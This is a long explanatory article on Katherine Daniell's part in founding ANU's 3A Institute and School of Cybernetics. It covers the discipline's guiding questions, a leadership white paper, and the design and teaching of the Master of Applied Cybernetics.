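# Katherine Daniell's role in founding the 3A Institute and the ANU School of Cybernetics

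## Who founded the institute and the school, and what Daniell did

Katherine Daniell is an Australian engineer and scholar of water governance who directs the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The school grew out of the 3A Institute, which the anthropologist Genevieve Bell started at ANU in 2017 to build a new applied science, or branch of engineering, for systems that run on AI. The three As are autonomy (how far a system acts without instruction), agency (what limits people set on it) and assurance (how they can know it is safe). Daniell was the institute's research lead and the first convenor of its Master of Applied Cybernetics, responsible for the degree's design, teaching team and running. She took over as director of the school in March 2024.

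Bell founded both the institute and the school. It is harder to say how much of the other work Daniell did, because the institute, the degree and the school followed one another and involved many of the same people, and short biographies tend not to distinguish between them.

### Cybernetics, feedback and cyber-physical systems

Cybernetics studies how people steer systems of humans, machines and environments, and how such systems steer themselves, through communication and feedback. Feedback is information about an action's effects that comes back and changes the next action. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the term "cybernetics" in 1947 or 1948 from a Greek word for steering, as a graduate of the master's degree explains in ANU's *Reimagining cybernetics for the future* (2022).

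A cyber-physical system is one in which computing senses and acts on the physical world. An ordinary thermostat uses simple feedback, turning the boiler on when the room is cold and off once it is warm enough. A thermostat that is connected to the internet, detects who is at home and sets the heating times automatically is part of a cyber-physical system. Self-driving vehicles and automated irrigation networks are larger examples. The 3A Institute's *3Ai's shortlisting in the AFR Higher Education Awards* (2020) describes such systems more briefly as "connected, sensing, computational systems".

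A cybernetician looking at the house would also count the weather outside and the family members who disagree about the setting as part of the system. Bell said in InnovationAus' *Cybernetics and the future of policy* that the systems that matter "always include the human, the ecological, and the technical". They don't have to be new, and Daniell's examples include Australia's overland telegraph line, the steam engine and Aboriginal fish traps. When the school held its official launch, ANU had Daniell explain the field to the public in *What is Cybernetics?* (2022).

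### Daniell's training and her arrival

Daniell came to the institute from water and public policy. She took a double degree in civil engineering and arts at the University of Adelaide, according to ANU's research portal. Her PhD was a co-tutelle, shared between ANU and AgroParisTech, a French institute for the life and environmental sciences. She did it on a 2005 John Monash Scholarship, as the John Monash Foundation's *Prof Katherine Daniell* records, and also worked at IRSTEA, then a French public research institute for the environment and agriculture.

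Daniell's research is on collaborative approaches to policy, often on water governance. Much of it concerns participatory governance, in which people who use a shared system, such as a river, or are affected by decisions about it, help make those decisions. At ANU she worked in the H.C. Coombs Policy Forum and in two other centres, one for European studies and one for policy innovation, partly on European Union projects that built a dialogue on science and technology between Europe and the Pacific. She convened courses on environmental policy and participatory resource management at the university's Fenner School of Environment and Society, and taught executive courses on multi-level governance. Her teaching experience and her research on how people with different training and interests reach decisions together were probably more useful than a background in machine learning for a degree that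 would mix engineers with anthropologists and lawyers.

Daniell does not seem to have been part of the founding group. ANU's entry for the institute's first project, *Institute of Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Collaboration Start-Up Phase*, which ran from 4 September 2017 to 4 March 2019, lists Bell as leader and Caitlin Bentley, Maia Gould, Rob Hanson and Kobi Leins as co-investigators, but does not list Daniell. Her absence is limited evidence, because someone can work at an institute without being an investigator on a particular project, and the school places her there from the "early days". She most likely arrived in 2018, when the institute was preparing to start teaching.

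Policy Forum's *Katherine Daniell*, a biography from those years, lists her as both research lead at the 3A Institute and associate professor at the Fenner School, so she did not leave environmental policy to join the institute. Her paper *Building a new branch of engineering* (Daniell, 2020) gives the clearest picture of what a research lead did. It describes staff drawing new research into the curriculum "as soon as preliminary insights are available" and then revising what they taught. Because staff taught their findings and tried them out in class, leading the research and convening the degree must have been hard to tell apart.

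### From the institute to the school

Bell joined ANU in 2017 after 18 years in Silicon Valley, where she had helped to guide product development, social science and design research at the chipmaker Intel. She was still a vice president and senior fellow at Intel six years later, according to *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell to become ANU's first female vice-chancellor* (Radford, 2023). ANU hired her as the first of five entrepreneurial fellows, as part of a ten-year plan to expand engineering and computer science.

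The institute had a partner from the beginning in Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* described the institute as "co-founded" with Data61, and Startup Daily's *Australian National University partners with CSIRO's Data61 to tackle AI regulations* (2017) likewise said that the two organisations were developing it together. Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, called his organisation a "Founding Partner" and said it was contributing talent and resources. Bell used the same phrase a year later. "Founding partner" is a safer description than "co-founder" because, whatever Data61 contributed, Bell led the institute and ANU housed it.

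The institute launched a pilot curriculum in September 2018. That December, Microsoft, KPMG and the Macquarie Group, an Australian financial services company, signed on as supporters, according to iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*. The first master's cohort followed in 2019. The ANU School of Cybernetics indirectly confirms the year by calling the 2021 students its third cohort.

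The pilot also explains a small disagreement over when Daniell was convenor. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Professor Katherine Daniell* and the university's research portal both give 2019 to 2022, while the International Federation for Systems Research (IFSR) gives 2018 as the start. If she prepared the degree during the pilot and ran it once students had enrolled, both starting dates are defensible, but 2019 is the right one for the degree itself.

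The school gives its founding date as 1 January 2021. In September 2020 the 3A Institute still described itself as an innovation institute within the College of Engineering and Computer Science, so a founding date of 2020 could refer at most to the planning. By May 2021 the school was hiring. In *Moving to the School of Cybernetics*, Swift (2021) announced that he was leaving ANU's School of Computing for "the new School of Cybernetics" that July. The school officially launched on 29 November 2022 with an exhibition of more than 100 historical and contemporary works of art and technology in its home, the Birch Building. OpenGov Asia reported that by then the school offered the master's degree, a PhD program that recruits students as a cohort, and short courses for organisations and individuals.

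ANU named Bell its next vice-chancellor in September 2023, and she began on 1 January 2024. An acting director led the school for the next twelve weeks. Daniell's two-year term as director began on 25 March 2024, according to the school's announcement, *School of Cybernetics announces new Director*.

That notice called her "School Director". Six months later, the ANU School of Cybernetics' *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024) called her "School of Cybernetics Director" in its subtitle but "Interim Director" in its text, and Daniell herself spoke of "the Interim Director role". A third page, ANU's *Professor Katherine Daniell*, lists "Research Lead, 3A Institute", "Interim Director" and "Director" together, which suggests that new titles were added without removing the old ones. The simplest reading is that ANU gave her a fixed term while it decided who would lead the school in the longer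 term, and that people used "Director" and "Interim Director" for the same job.

In the 2024 interview, Daniell said that coming from inside the school had helped her keep it stable through the change of leader. She also said its work had shifted from explaining cybernetics to using it. She had found aligning the school's strategy, both internally and within the college and university, the hardest part.

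In 2025 the school became part of a new College of Systems and Society. That October, ANU Reporter's *New dean appointed to lead the ANU College of Systems and Society* introduced the college's dean, Professor Quigley, who came from Data61, the institute's founding partner. By then, an interim vice-chancellor had replaced Bell.

Daniell stayed on as director after her two years ended in March 2026. The school's profile listed her as director without qualification in July, as did the ANU Fenner School's *Katherine Daniell* in August. On 4 September, the ANU School of Cybernetics announced that its "director" had won election to a "global system research role". The role is probably at the IFSR, an umbrella organisation for the systems sciences and cybernetics. The IFSR publishes a profile of Daniell, and its previous executive committee's term ended in 2026. The committee listed in the IFSR's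 *International Society for the Systems Sciences* did not include her, which would fit with a first election this year. Her exact office is less certain.

### Dividing the credit

Sources largely agree that Bell founded the school. ANU names her as founder and as inaugural director from 2021 to 2023. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) in effect does the same, and Radford wrote that Bell "led the design and establishment" of the school. When the school announced Daniell's appointment, it credited her with "a key role" in establishing it and called Bell the founder.

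"Key role" is vague, and universities write such notices to congratulate people, but the master's program is a specific example of what Daniell did. When the school opened in January 2021, the program had already admitted two cohorts, with a third to follow, and Daniell had convened it since the first. She later served as associate dean for education in the college. She also led research that Bell worked on. ANU lists Daniell as lead investigator of a 2023 project about the prehistory of cybernetic systems, and Bell as one of her seven co-investigators.

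The John Monash Foundation goes much further. In its blurb for a podcast interview with Daniell, the foundation credits her with establishing the school's master's program "in only five weeks". In the same sentence, it calls the program the first new school at ANU in nearly half a century, confusing the degree with a school that opened two years after the degree's first intake. Five weeks cannot account for the creation of the school, which followed more than three years of work at the institute, or for the full development of the degree. The pilot curriculum came a year after the institute's founding, and in September 2020 the 3A Institute described itself as two years into researching, designing, teaching and revising the program.

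Something smaller could well have taken five weeks, such as a first outline of the courses or the proposal that got the degree through the university in time for a 2019 intake. Bell did tell iTnews that the pilot was a way to prototype a new kind of education quickly. The five-week figure may even have come from Daniell, since she was the guest. But it does not appear in her 2020 article, her fullest written account of the work from that period. Without knowing what began and ended in those weeks, we can treat the figure only as an anecdote about speed, and it is poor evidence of authorship.

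The 2020 article also gives Daniell much less credit than the blurb does. She wrote "we" almost throughout, described a teaching team in which each member brought material from a different discipline, and called the result "a collective story". She thanked her colleagues Ellen O'Brien and Maia Gould for getting the text into shape. Gould had been one of Bell's co-investigators in the start-up phase, before Daniell appears in the institute's records. Daniell argued that a new field takes its character from the values of its leaders and of the people who join early, and she named Bell as the leader. By that argument, Bell set the project's direction and the resulting discipline belonged to everyone who taught or studied there in the first years, while Daniell's role was to convene them.

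## Defining the discipline and its questions

The people Daniell convened were building a discipline that did not exist yet. Its founder, Bell, at first called it a new applied science. According to Seriously Social's *Genevieve Bell*, its purpose was to manage the impact of AI on humanity through better design and management of technology. Partnership on AI's *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)* gives a more ambitious goal, a future of "equality, sustainability and happiness". By 2020 Bell was calling it a new branch of engineering that would take AI "safely, sustainably and responsibly to scale", as she told the podcast Seriously Social in *Artificial Intelligence*.

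When a system goes to scale, its setting changes as well as the number of copies. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* describes technologies that many organisations and governments adopt, that connect to other intelligent systems, and that end up far from where engineers designed them. A delivery robot may be harmless on one campus but a serious nuisance once five companies run thousands of them in cities with different laws.

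The definition did not satisfy one ANU teacher, who wrote of the new science twelve days before the master's program launched, "exactly what that is, I am not sure" (Higher Education Whisperer, *Launch of the ANU 3Ai Masters Program 15 February*, 2019).

### The argument for a new kind of engineer

The school argues for the new discipline in *Australian National University School of Cybernetics*, on the website of an arts partner, Australasian Dance Collective. It says that when people invent, sell and run new technologies, new practitioners emerge to manage them. Programmable computers led to software engineering, and cyber-physical systems will likewise lead to a new type of engineer, whose title nobody knows yet. The school adds that a safe, sustainable and responsible future depends on these engineers, which is a reason to start training them now.

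One precedent is weak evidence for a prediction. Existing professions often absorb a new technology, as civil engineers did with reinforced concrete and electrical engineers did with the transistor. Engineers are already doing something similar with autonomous systems. ANU reported that in June 2024 Zena Assaad, from its School of Engineering, led a workshop on deploying safe and trusted autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. In Britain, Cranfield University's *Centre for Assured and Connected Autonomy* describes engineers working on assurance at every level from a vehicle's controls to its whole mission.

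Software engineering grew out of work people were already doing for employers who needed programs, whereas Bell planned to start with the discipline itself and "teach it into existence, study it into existence, theorise it into existence". Graduates of such a program could be very useful even if no employer ever advertised for their profession.

The argument holds up better as the weaker claim that people from different fields should learn a common set of questions, whether or not a new profession follows. No existing profession covers everything involved in flying a drone over a suburb. An aerospace engineer can show that the drone's controller is stable, but whether anyone should fly it there is also a matter for lawyers, regulators and the people who live there.

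### The six questions

The 3A Institute started with three questions, one of them about autonomy. In an article for Policy Forum, Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) describe autonomy as the degree to which a system can decide on its actions without an operator. The institute also asks how an autonomous system differs from an automated one. The usual answer is that an automated system follows a fixed routine, while an autonomous one chooses what to do based on the circumstances.

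Agency concerns the limits on a system's choices. In 2019 Bell, Daniell and McLennan asked whether a system would exert power on behalf of others, bear responsibility, and be subject to laws and controls. In its later version, the school asks whether a system that learns may change its own behaviour, how people can override it, and who has access to the override. The school also asks how far the system should decide without human intervention, which is very close to the 2019 definition of autonomy. The two concepts are easier to distinguish if autonomy means what a system can do without instruction and agency means what people allow it to do. If a car can drive itself anywhere but its owner restricts it to motorways, it has a lot of autonomy but much less agency.

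Assurance is about how people establish that a system is safe and secure, and whether the laws that apply to it are adequate. It also includes reassuring users and the wider community, which is a separate job because people's trust in a system doesn't always match how safe it is.

The three later questions are about interfaces, indicators and intent. Interfaces are the ways people interact with a system, including how they know they are dealing with AI. Indicators are the measures of its performance, which the school wants to extend beyond productivity and efficiency. Intent covers why the system exists, whom it serves, and the balance of power between those who commission it, those who build it and those who live with it.

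The 2019 article already included all three, with "purpose" in place of intent. It also included a seventh question, about context: where does the system operate, and where are its boundaries? That question was no longer on the list by October 2020, when Bell (2020) presented six in *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*. That is a pity, because the answers to the other six depend on what counts as part of the system.

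A hypothetical irrigation network, not one of the institute's own examples, shows how the questions work together. Suppose a company supplies water to 200 farms from a canal. Sensors measure soil moisture and flow, and software forecasts demand and moves the gates.

The network is autonomous to the extent that its software moves gates overnight without anyone's approval. To limit its agency, the company might let it change a farm's delivery by up to 10 per cent and require a person to approve anything larger. Someone must also be able to override the gates at any hour, and the company has to decide whether that is its engineer, the river authority or the farmer. Assurance would involve testing the network with broken sensors, keeping logs that a regulator can inspect, and testing again before using the same software in a drier valley. The interface matters most to a farmer who finds a gate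 closed and needs to know that software closed it, why it did so, and how to object.

The trouble starts with indicators. In a dry week the canal has 100 megalitres left. An orchard can use 80 megalitres and earns $400 from each, while a dairy farm can use 60 and earns $150 from each. Software that maximises revenue gives the orchard 80, the dairy farm 20 and the river nothing, for a total of $35,000. If the company instead leaves 20 megalitres in the river and splits the rest equally, revenue falls to $22,000. The second plan earns much less, but people in the district may prefer it. If the company built the network to keep both the farms and the river going through a drought, it chose an indicator that works against its intent.

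Daniell raised a similar worry about real systems in 2022, when she told ANU that poorly designed energy and water efficiency schemes can harm people's mental health and make them less able or willing to make good decisions for the planet.

The six questions make such choices explicit, but they do not determine how much water the river should get or how much testing is enough. Engineers usually need standards and thresholds to decide that. Bell conceded to InnovationAus that cybernetics practitioners need to do better at studying metrics.

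### Telegraph lines and fish traps

Most of these questions also apply to systems without any AI, which is why Daniell includes the overland telegraph and Aboriginal fish traps in cybernetics. The telegraph line had almost no autonomy, but it is still worth asking whom it served and whose land it crossed. Completed in 1872, it linked undersea cables from Java through Darwin to Adelaide, connecting Australia to the rest of the world. The ANU School of Cybernetics explains in *Start Up Nation* that knowing such histories helps it ask better questions and reveals lessons that others have already learned. Its researchers have also published findings on the tools left at a repeater station on Arabana Country in South Australia, according to the school's *What can telegraphy teach us about technology?* (2025).

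The Brewarrina fish traps, or Baiame's Ngunnhu, are curved dry-stone walls in the Barwon River in New South Wales, on Ngemba land. They trap fish at different river levels, and stone pens keep the catch in cool running water. In *Touching the future*, Bell acknowledges that estimates of their age range from 4,000 to 40,000 years, although on the podcast she gave the highest figure as fact. She admires the traps as a technical system that was safe, sustainable and responsible, and wants new technology to have the same qualities. Their long life is good evidence that they were sustainable, but weaker evidence that they were safe.

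Daniell is more interested in who ran the fish traps, which in her account depended on governing arrangements between families and nations. She calls Indigenous peoples Australia's "first cyberneticists" and has written about Indigenous water engineering with Bradley Moggridge. The traps involved feedback in the ordinary cybernetic sense, because people had to understand the river and its fish and keep maintaining the walls. But a definition this broad could cover almost any lasting human activity, so the word "cybernetics" alone does little to explain what the school does differently.

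### Daniell on participation

Daniell develops the point about governance in the first chapter of Hassenforder and Ferrand's *Transformative Participation for Socio-Ecological Sustainability* (2024), a book on involving people in environmental decisions. She argues that communities that have lasted in one place worked out rights, responsibilities and relationships for looking after it. Her examples include the fish traps, terraced farms in South-East Asia and the Dutch water boards. She thinks such arrangements are harder to sustain now because populations are larger, people re-engineer their environments faster, and many governing bodies work under different rules and for different purposes. The results can include exclusion and waste.

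She then turns to the years around 1968, when several ideas about systems and power developed together. Sherry Arnstein published her "ladder" of participation, whose higher rungs give citizens real power over decisions. The Groupe des Dix in France used cybernetics to bring science and politics closer. Operations researchers, who had relied on quantitative methods, began to write about "messes" and "wicked problems" that those methods handled badly. Daniell traces the book's participatory tools, which a group based in Montpellier developed for water management, to "a cybernetic, complex systems and engaged political approach".

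Parts of the chapter are closer to a list than an argument, and it does not show that one idea led to another just because many appeared in the same few years. But the chapter does explain how Daniell could move from water governance to cybernetics without really changing subject, since in both she studies how people with different knowledge and goals steer something that none of them controls.

### The leadership white paper

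Daniell applied the same thinking to organisations in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Re/defining Leadership in the 21st century*, a 2022 white paper she wrote with Maia Gould, Andrew Meares and Bell, in collaboration with the Menzies Foundation. They start from the premise that "the system is the critical unit of analysis". They prefer to discuss "skills for leading change", which anyone can have, rather than leaders, and want to avoid dividing people into leaders and led or tying leadership to rank. They also argue that an organisation's goals shape what its members do, sometimes without the members noticing. For example, a company may sincerely want to help its community, but its duties to shareholders can pull it in another direction.

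They offer four principles. Feedback means tracing the effects of an action through people, technology and the environment together. In the irrigation example, farmers would change what they plant in response to the software, which would change the data it learns from. The principle of connections is that relationships between things matter more than the things themselves. Plurality of perspectives means accepting that people will disagree about a system's boundaries and goals, and that choosing them is political. For example, a farmer may draw the boundary at the farm gate and an ecologist may draw it at the river mouth. Synergy, an idea they take from the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, means aligning individual goals with those of the group.

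Plurality and synergy are in tension because a group with many perspectives will often have trouble aligning its goals. The proposed response is "productive discomfort", which means that people should learn to work with the friction instead of smoothing it over. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include a way for managers to judge when to end the debate and make a decision.

The white paper also uses requisite variety, British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as the disturbances it must counter. In Ashby's simplest case, the same response to different disturbances always produces different outcomes. If there are twelve disturbances and the regulator has only three responses, it must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, which produces at least four outcomes. To keep the outcome the same for all twelve,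 it needs twelve responses. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

The paper concludes from this that organisations need "a diversity of voices" to keep adapting. It acknowledges that Ashby was writing about closed systems, and uses later work by Gregory Bateson and Stafford Beer to extend his idea to living systems. But the conclusion needs another step, because Ashby counted responses rather than people. Diversity helps a group regulate something only if it widens what the group can notice and do. A committee of twelve people from twelve professions still has only two responses if all it can do is approve or reject a proposal.

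Daniell's advice to companies in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025) comes close to supplying that step. She said teachers in the school's executive courses used to ask participants to draw an AI expert, and the drawings often showed a man with a briefcase, spreadsheets and graphs. She wants executives to see that lawyers, engineers, artists and content creators are each experts in parts of an AI system, and to look for gaps between them. She recommends bringing them together to work through scenarios, such as a cyberattack or another pandemic, and then training staff to respond.

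Daniell also holds boards responsible for checking the risks that AI poses to their organisations. This answers an obvious worry about the white paper, that nobody is accountable if leadership belongs to the whole system. She said many senior executives don't know where their data goes or what values and biases their AI products contain. She wants leaders to have "collective systems awareness" rather than to be the smartest person in the room.

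Few of these ideas are Daniell's alone. The three founding questions belong to the institute that Bell set up, and Daniell helped set out the longer list in 2019. Both women use the example of the fish traps. The white paper has four authors and borrows openly from earlier cyberneticians, so her share of it is impossible to measure. The idea most clearly hers is that people can engineer participation itself by designing who takes part and how. For this, the white paper cites her book on participatory water management, published in 2012, five years before the institute was founded.

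### From engineering to societal transformation

The mission changed as the institute became a school. In 2022, a note accompanying an interview by Bell and Euchner still described it as building a new branch of engineering. By February 2023, the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Applying cybernetics and collective intelligence to system reform* presented cybernetics as a tool for "navigating major societal transformations" through training, policy and safer systems. Bell was still director then, so Daniell inherited the new wording. Her own contribution was to push for the practical use of cybernetics. In 2024, she told the school that it was moving from explaining cybernetics to using it, and she linked this shift to her chapter on participation.

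The school presents its new mission as a continuation of the old one, with the same goal of a safe, sustainable and responsible future and cybernetics as the way to reach it. But the new mission is much harder to fail, because a tool for navigating change could help a little almost anywhere. By contrast, outsiders can check whether a branch of engineering exists by looking for employers who hire its graduates and professional bodies that recognise them.

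Critics see the school as drifting away from engineering. The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* contrasts ANU's cybernetics with other versions of the field, which rely heavily on engineering, mathematics and physics. It describes ANU's version as "heavy on art and literature" and on Indigenous culture and knowledge, and reports that only a "tiny handful" of the listed academic staff have qualifications in engineering, computer systems or maths. Daniell, who has an engineering degree, is one of them.

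ANU argues that engineers who design and regulate AI-enabled systems need insights from psychology, anthropology and law as well as computer science. ANU's research portal describes the school's programs as extending computing and engineering with fields such as design ethnography, philosophy and history. SXSW Sydney's *ANU School of Cybernetics* lists AI, robotics and data science in the curriculum. This breadth has a precedent in the Macy Conferences, where cybernetics took shape between 1946 and 1953 and where anthropologists and psychiatrists joined mathematicians and physicists.

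That history supports a mixed staff, but mathematicians were a large part of the mix. A list of subjects does not show how deeply students learn them, and the white paper discusses feedback without the mathematics that control engineers use to tell whether a system will settle or become unstable. This matters little in a paper for managers, but it matters more for the original plan to train a new type of engineer, who would eventually have to judge whether the irrigation software was safe to switch on. "Drift" is probably the wrong word, though, because an anthropologist founded the institute and its questions were social as well as technical from the start.

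## Designing and teaching the master's degree

Daniell and her colleagues had to turn these questions into a one-year course, with less time than they had expected. The original plan was to research case studies for three years before offering a master's degree. In early 2018 Bell told her small team to start straight away, because she thought the world would have changed too much by 2021, according to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020). The ANU teacher who had doubted the new science came to the opening in February 2019, and warned in Higher Education Whisperer's *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and even more rarely succeed.

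Bell set the timetable, and Daniell convened the degree until 2022. The John Monash Foundation's *John Monash Scholars design a world-first graduate program* credits her and Amy McLennan, a research fellow at the institute, with designing and prototyping it from its launch. The team worked on every stage, from choosing students to keeping in touch with graduates. The 3A Institute reported that adjusting any stage changed something elsewhere in the program.

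### Choosing a cohort

The ANU School of Cybernetics admits up to 20 students a year. Its application pack for 2027 entry, *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, required a CV, a cover letter of up to two pages, the names of two referees and a "portfolio piece" in any form. Earlier applicants have sent essays, songs, poems, animations and game code. The school then interviews a shortlist. It looks for people who have led in their own field, can explain complex ideas to different audiences, and cope well with risk and uncertainty. Applicants don't need to know how to code, although some familiarity helps, according to the pack.

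Applicants don't need a first degree. Most qualify with an honours degree, or with an ordinary bachelor's degree and three years of professional work, and both routes require good grades. Those without a degree can qualify with 15 years of professional work, or with eight years and a good score on a standardised graduate admissions test. In 2021, ANU's *Master of Applied Cybernetics* listed similar routes as admission requirements and usually expected graduates to have studied a "cognate discipline". These disciplines included physics, agriculture, law and religious studies, so almost any graduate met this expectation. The 2027 pack calls the routes an "assumed level of knowledge" and encourages people who fall short to apply anyway.

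The most unusual decision was to select students as a group instead of as 20 individuals. The John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021* explains that the institute chose students "on a cohort basis" to get a mix of backgrounds, experiences and demographics. Suppose that 12 of the 20 highest-scoring applicants are software engineers. A panel choosing strictly by score would take all 12, while one choosing a cohort might take four and give the other eight places to applicants who scored slightly lower, such as a nurse, a farmer and a magistrate. The school has not published how it weighs the mix against individual merit. Its packs for 2025 and 2026 stated that the panel would rank applications, but the 2027 pack does not.

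Choosing students this way makes sense because people from different professions notice different things. A nurse, for example, will see problems in a hospital's scheduling software that an engineer will miss. A new field also has few textbooks, so the students' own experience has to supply some of the content, and the institute reported that its teaching drew on this experience far more than it had expected. When ANU nominated the degree to Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, it also argued on grounds of fairness that a new discipline should include people whom others had excluded.

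One disadvantage is that a strong applicant can miss out because of who else applied that year. A bigger one is the degree's small scale. According to the Menzies Foundation's *Transformative leadership education*, around six educators do most of the teaching, or about one for every two or three students. Even if every cohort were full, the degree would produce only 200 graduates in a decade.

Daniell and her co-authors conceded in the ANU School of Cybernetics white paper on leadership that teaching 10 to 20 people a year "is not enough". They proposed festival-style events, online courses and short videos to reach more people. The institute had already turned some of the first cohort's material into short courses and tried them in large Australian companies. These formats can spread the questions widely, but they can't give people a year in the same mixed group. If the team is right that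 much of the learning comes from the group, the short versions should be less effective.

### Four courses and 40 hours a week

The degree is worth 48 units and has four compulsory courses.

| Course | Units | Semester 1 | Semester 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems | 12 | 20 hours a week | – |
| Building Cyber-Physical Systems | 24 | 20 hours a week | 20 hours a week |
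| Cybernetic Practice | 12 | – | 20 hours a week |
| Applied Cybernetics Professional Experience | 0 | 140 hours in total, by the end of the year | |

The 2027 application pack lists Cybernetic Practice in Semester 1, which is almost certainly a mistake. Students would work 60 hours a week in the first semester and 20 in the second, although ANU tells them in the same pack to expect about 40 throughout. ANU also requires them to complete Framing Questions, a first-semester course, before they enrol in Cybernetic Practice. In 2023, ANU taught Cybernetic Practice in the second semester, from 24 July to 27 October. The graduate certificate for students who leave early consists of Framing Questions and the first half of Building, which together make up a full semester's work. The mistake goes back at least to the 2025 pack.

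ANU expects about 130 hours of work for every six units. That comes to 1,040 hours for the whole degree, or 26 weeks of 40 hours each, not counting the placement.

Students now spend about 12 hours a week in class, according to the 2026 edition of the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics*. The 2025 edition listed about 20, with the same total of 40 hours a week. The change removes roughly 200 hours of class over a year, which could matter a lot in a degree that relies on students learning from one another, unless they spend much of the freed time on group projects.

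For the professional experience, students choose a placement with a partner organisation and keep a journal, which the school marks as pass or fail. The first cohort instead completed individual "capstone" projects for industry and research partners in early 2020.

Students who want to do more research can take the Master of Applied Cybernetics (Advanced), which adds a 24-unit project and lasts 18 months. They enrol in the ordinary master's first and apply to extend it later. The research plan counts for 10 per cent of the project's mark and the final output for 90 per cent, according to ANU. The output can be a 20,000-word thesis, or a creative work, white paper or business plan with a 5,000-word essay explaining its theory and its relevance to cybernetics. One examiner comes from the school and the other from elsewhere in the university.

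PhD applicants used to need the school's master's degree. ANU's *Doctor of Philosophy, School of Cybernetics* restricts entry to people who completed the master's with a grade average of at least 6 out of 7, but allows exemptions on the director's advice. The school's 2025 pack also described the master's as mandatory. In 2026 the school tells applicants that the master's is one path into the PhD but not a requirement, and that they should start by finding a supervisor. The rule therefore changed while Daniell was director, though it is unclear who made the decision.

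The old rule gave all the doctoral students the same grounding, which helps when a discipline is new, but it limited the recruiting pool to at most 20 graduates a year. The school still tries to keep each year's intake together. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, candidates have a panel of at least three supervisors, confirm their candidature at a shared conference and present their work at an annual offsite. A thesis can be a book-length text, a set of publications, creative works or an artefact.

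### Building things and asking questions

Framing Questions teaches students to hold off on solving problems. In the 2026 version, ANU organises the course into six fortnightly themes, from "languages and perspectives" to "algorithms and learning". Students take turns running an 80-minute session on the readings. Their largest assignment is a research proposal of up to 4,000 words, in which they pose questions about a system without necessarily trying to answer them.

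The course also has an exercise in imagining futures. Each group draws a prompt at random, such as "supply/flows" or "shelter/structures", and picks a cyber-physical system related to it. After five weeks, the group presents a story of the system's "multiple pasts, presents and futures" in any medium, then takes questions. A group that drew "supply/flows" could choose an irrigation network, trace it back to hand-operated gates, and imagine one future where the farmers own the software and another where a supermarket chain does.

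Building Cyber-Physical Systems is the practical half of the degree. Students learn basic programming in Python and put together hardware and software in a lab. Each student makes a prototype in the first semester. At the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026), one student showed a machine that detects the tempo of a beat a person sets and raps along to it. Another had built a rail system with two autonomous orbs that interpret the same motion data differently. Second-semester topics include machine learning, security and "graceful failures", in which a system breaks down without doing much harm.

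ANU says students "will not emerge from the course as qualified programmers or computer scientists", but they should know enough to discuss a system accurately and influence its design as part of a team. That is a realistic goal for people who may never have coded before, but it falls far short of training an engineer who could certify that a self-driving vehicle is safe. The degree therefore fits the weaker case for the discipline, that it gives people from different fields a common set of questions, much better than the stronger one.

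In Cybernetic Practice, students analyse existing systems from the outside. The reading list includes ProPublica's investigation linking the US Navy's touch-screen steering to the deaths of ten sailors. This is a good case for looking at a system from several perspectives, because each one alone would miss something. An engineer might start with the screen, a naval officer with the crew's training, and an accountant with the money the navy was trying to save.

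According to the white paper, the teachers also designed challenges to provoke the "productive discomfort" it recommends to organisations. A lawyer may spend days failing to get a sensor to work, while an engineer struggles to write about values. The white paper treats frustration in the lab as part of learning and stresses that students need to trust the group before they will take such risks.

The institute admitted that working with people who think differently sometimes led to "the most painful arguments". The ANU School of Cybernetics now warns applicants of a "moderate safety risk" to their psychological health because of the relationships that form within a cohort.

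### What the first three cohorts taught the team

The first cohort recorded its experiences in video diaries, surveys and review workshops, and staff added their own reflections. Students still take part in this research. The university has registered the degree as a research project with an ethics protocol and lists consenting students as co-investigators.

After three cohorts, the team concluded in the white paper that the program led to "deep personal learning and change". They also found that the change depended on the cohort and on how its students and staff got on, and that the teachers changed as well. The team was surprised that half of the 16 students in the first year wanted to go on to a PhD.

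The people who designed the degree, taught it and marked the work made these observations, without a comparison group. They had also selected students for their openness to risk and to other disciplines, and such people might have changed just as much in a different demanding year. Asking both the students and the shortlisted applicants who missed out the same questions before and after would have given a small but much more informative comparison. Even then, one of the team's findings would be hard to test. The team reported that the level of discomfort differed from year to year and appeared to suit each year's learners, but did not describe what an unsuitable level would look like.

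The observations are still useful for improving a course, which was their first purpose. Teachers don't need a control group to find out that students didn't understand the session on networks.

### The third prototype

Daniell described the 2021 intake as "the 3rd prototype" of the program and the 2022 intake as the fourth. The institute had planned to learn from four cohorts, so the prototype phase coincided almost exactly with her time as convenor. Henein and Daniell acknowledge in *How might cybernetic approaches be used to develop the sustainability* that many educational programs have used cybernetic principles for decades. Revising a course after student feedback is not new either, but it was less common to make changes while the first students were still partway through and to tell them beforehand that they would help shape the result.

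The second cohort included students from more countries than the first, and after a few weeks the pandemic moved all the teaching online. By the first semester of 2021, ANU again required on-campus attendance for Framing Questions, which Daniell convened. The institute said that students' reflections had changed its course design and teaching methods, but it did not specify how, so it is hard to trace any particular improvement to their feedback.

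The first course was called "Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I" in 2019, "Framing Questions about Cyber-physical Systems" by 2021, and "Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems" in the 2027 pack. The latest title is broader, since a cybernetic system, such as a fish trap, need not contain a computer.

The course descriptions also changed. In 2021 Daniell's course aimed to create "practitioners of the new branch of engineering", who were expected to respect the formal methods and legal requirements that shape engineering practice. The 2026 version aims to create practitioners of "Applied Cybernetics", and its learning outcomes no longer mention engineering. The description of Cybernetic Practice still referred to the new branch of engineering in 2023, after Daniell had stopped convening the degree. The 2025 pack already used the new titles.

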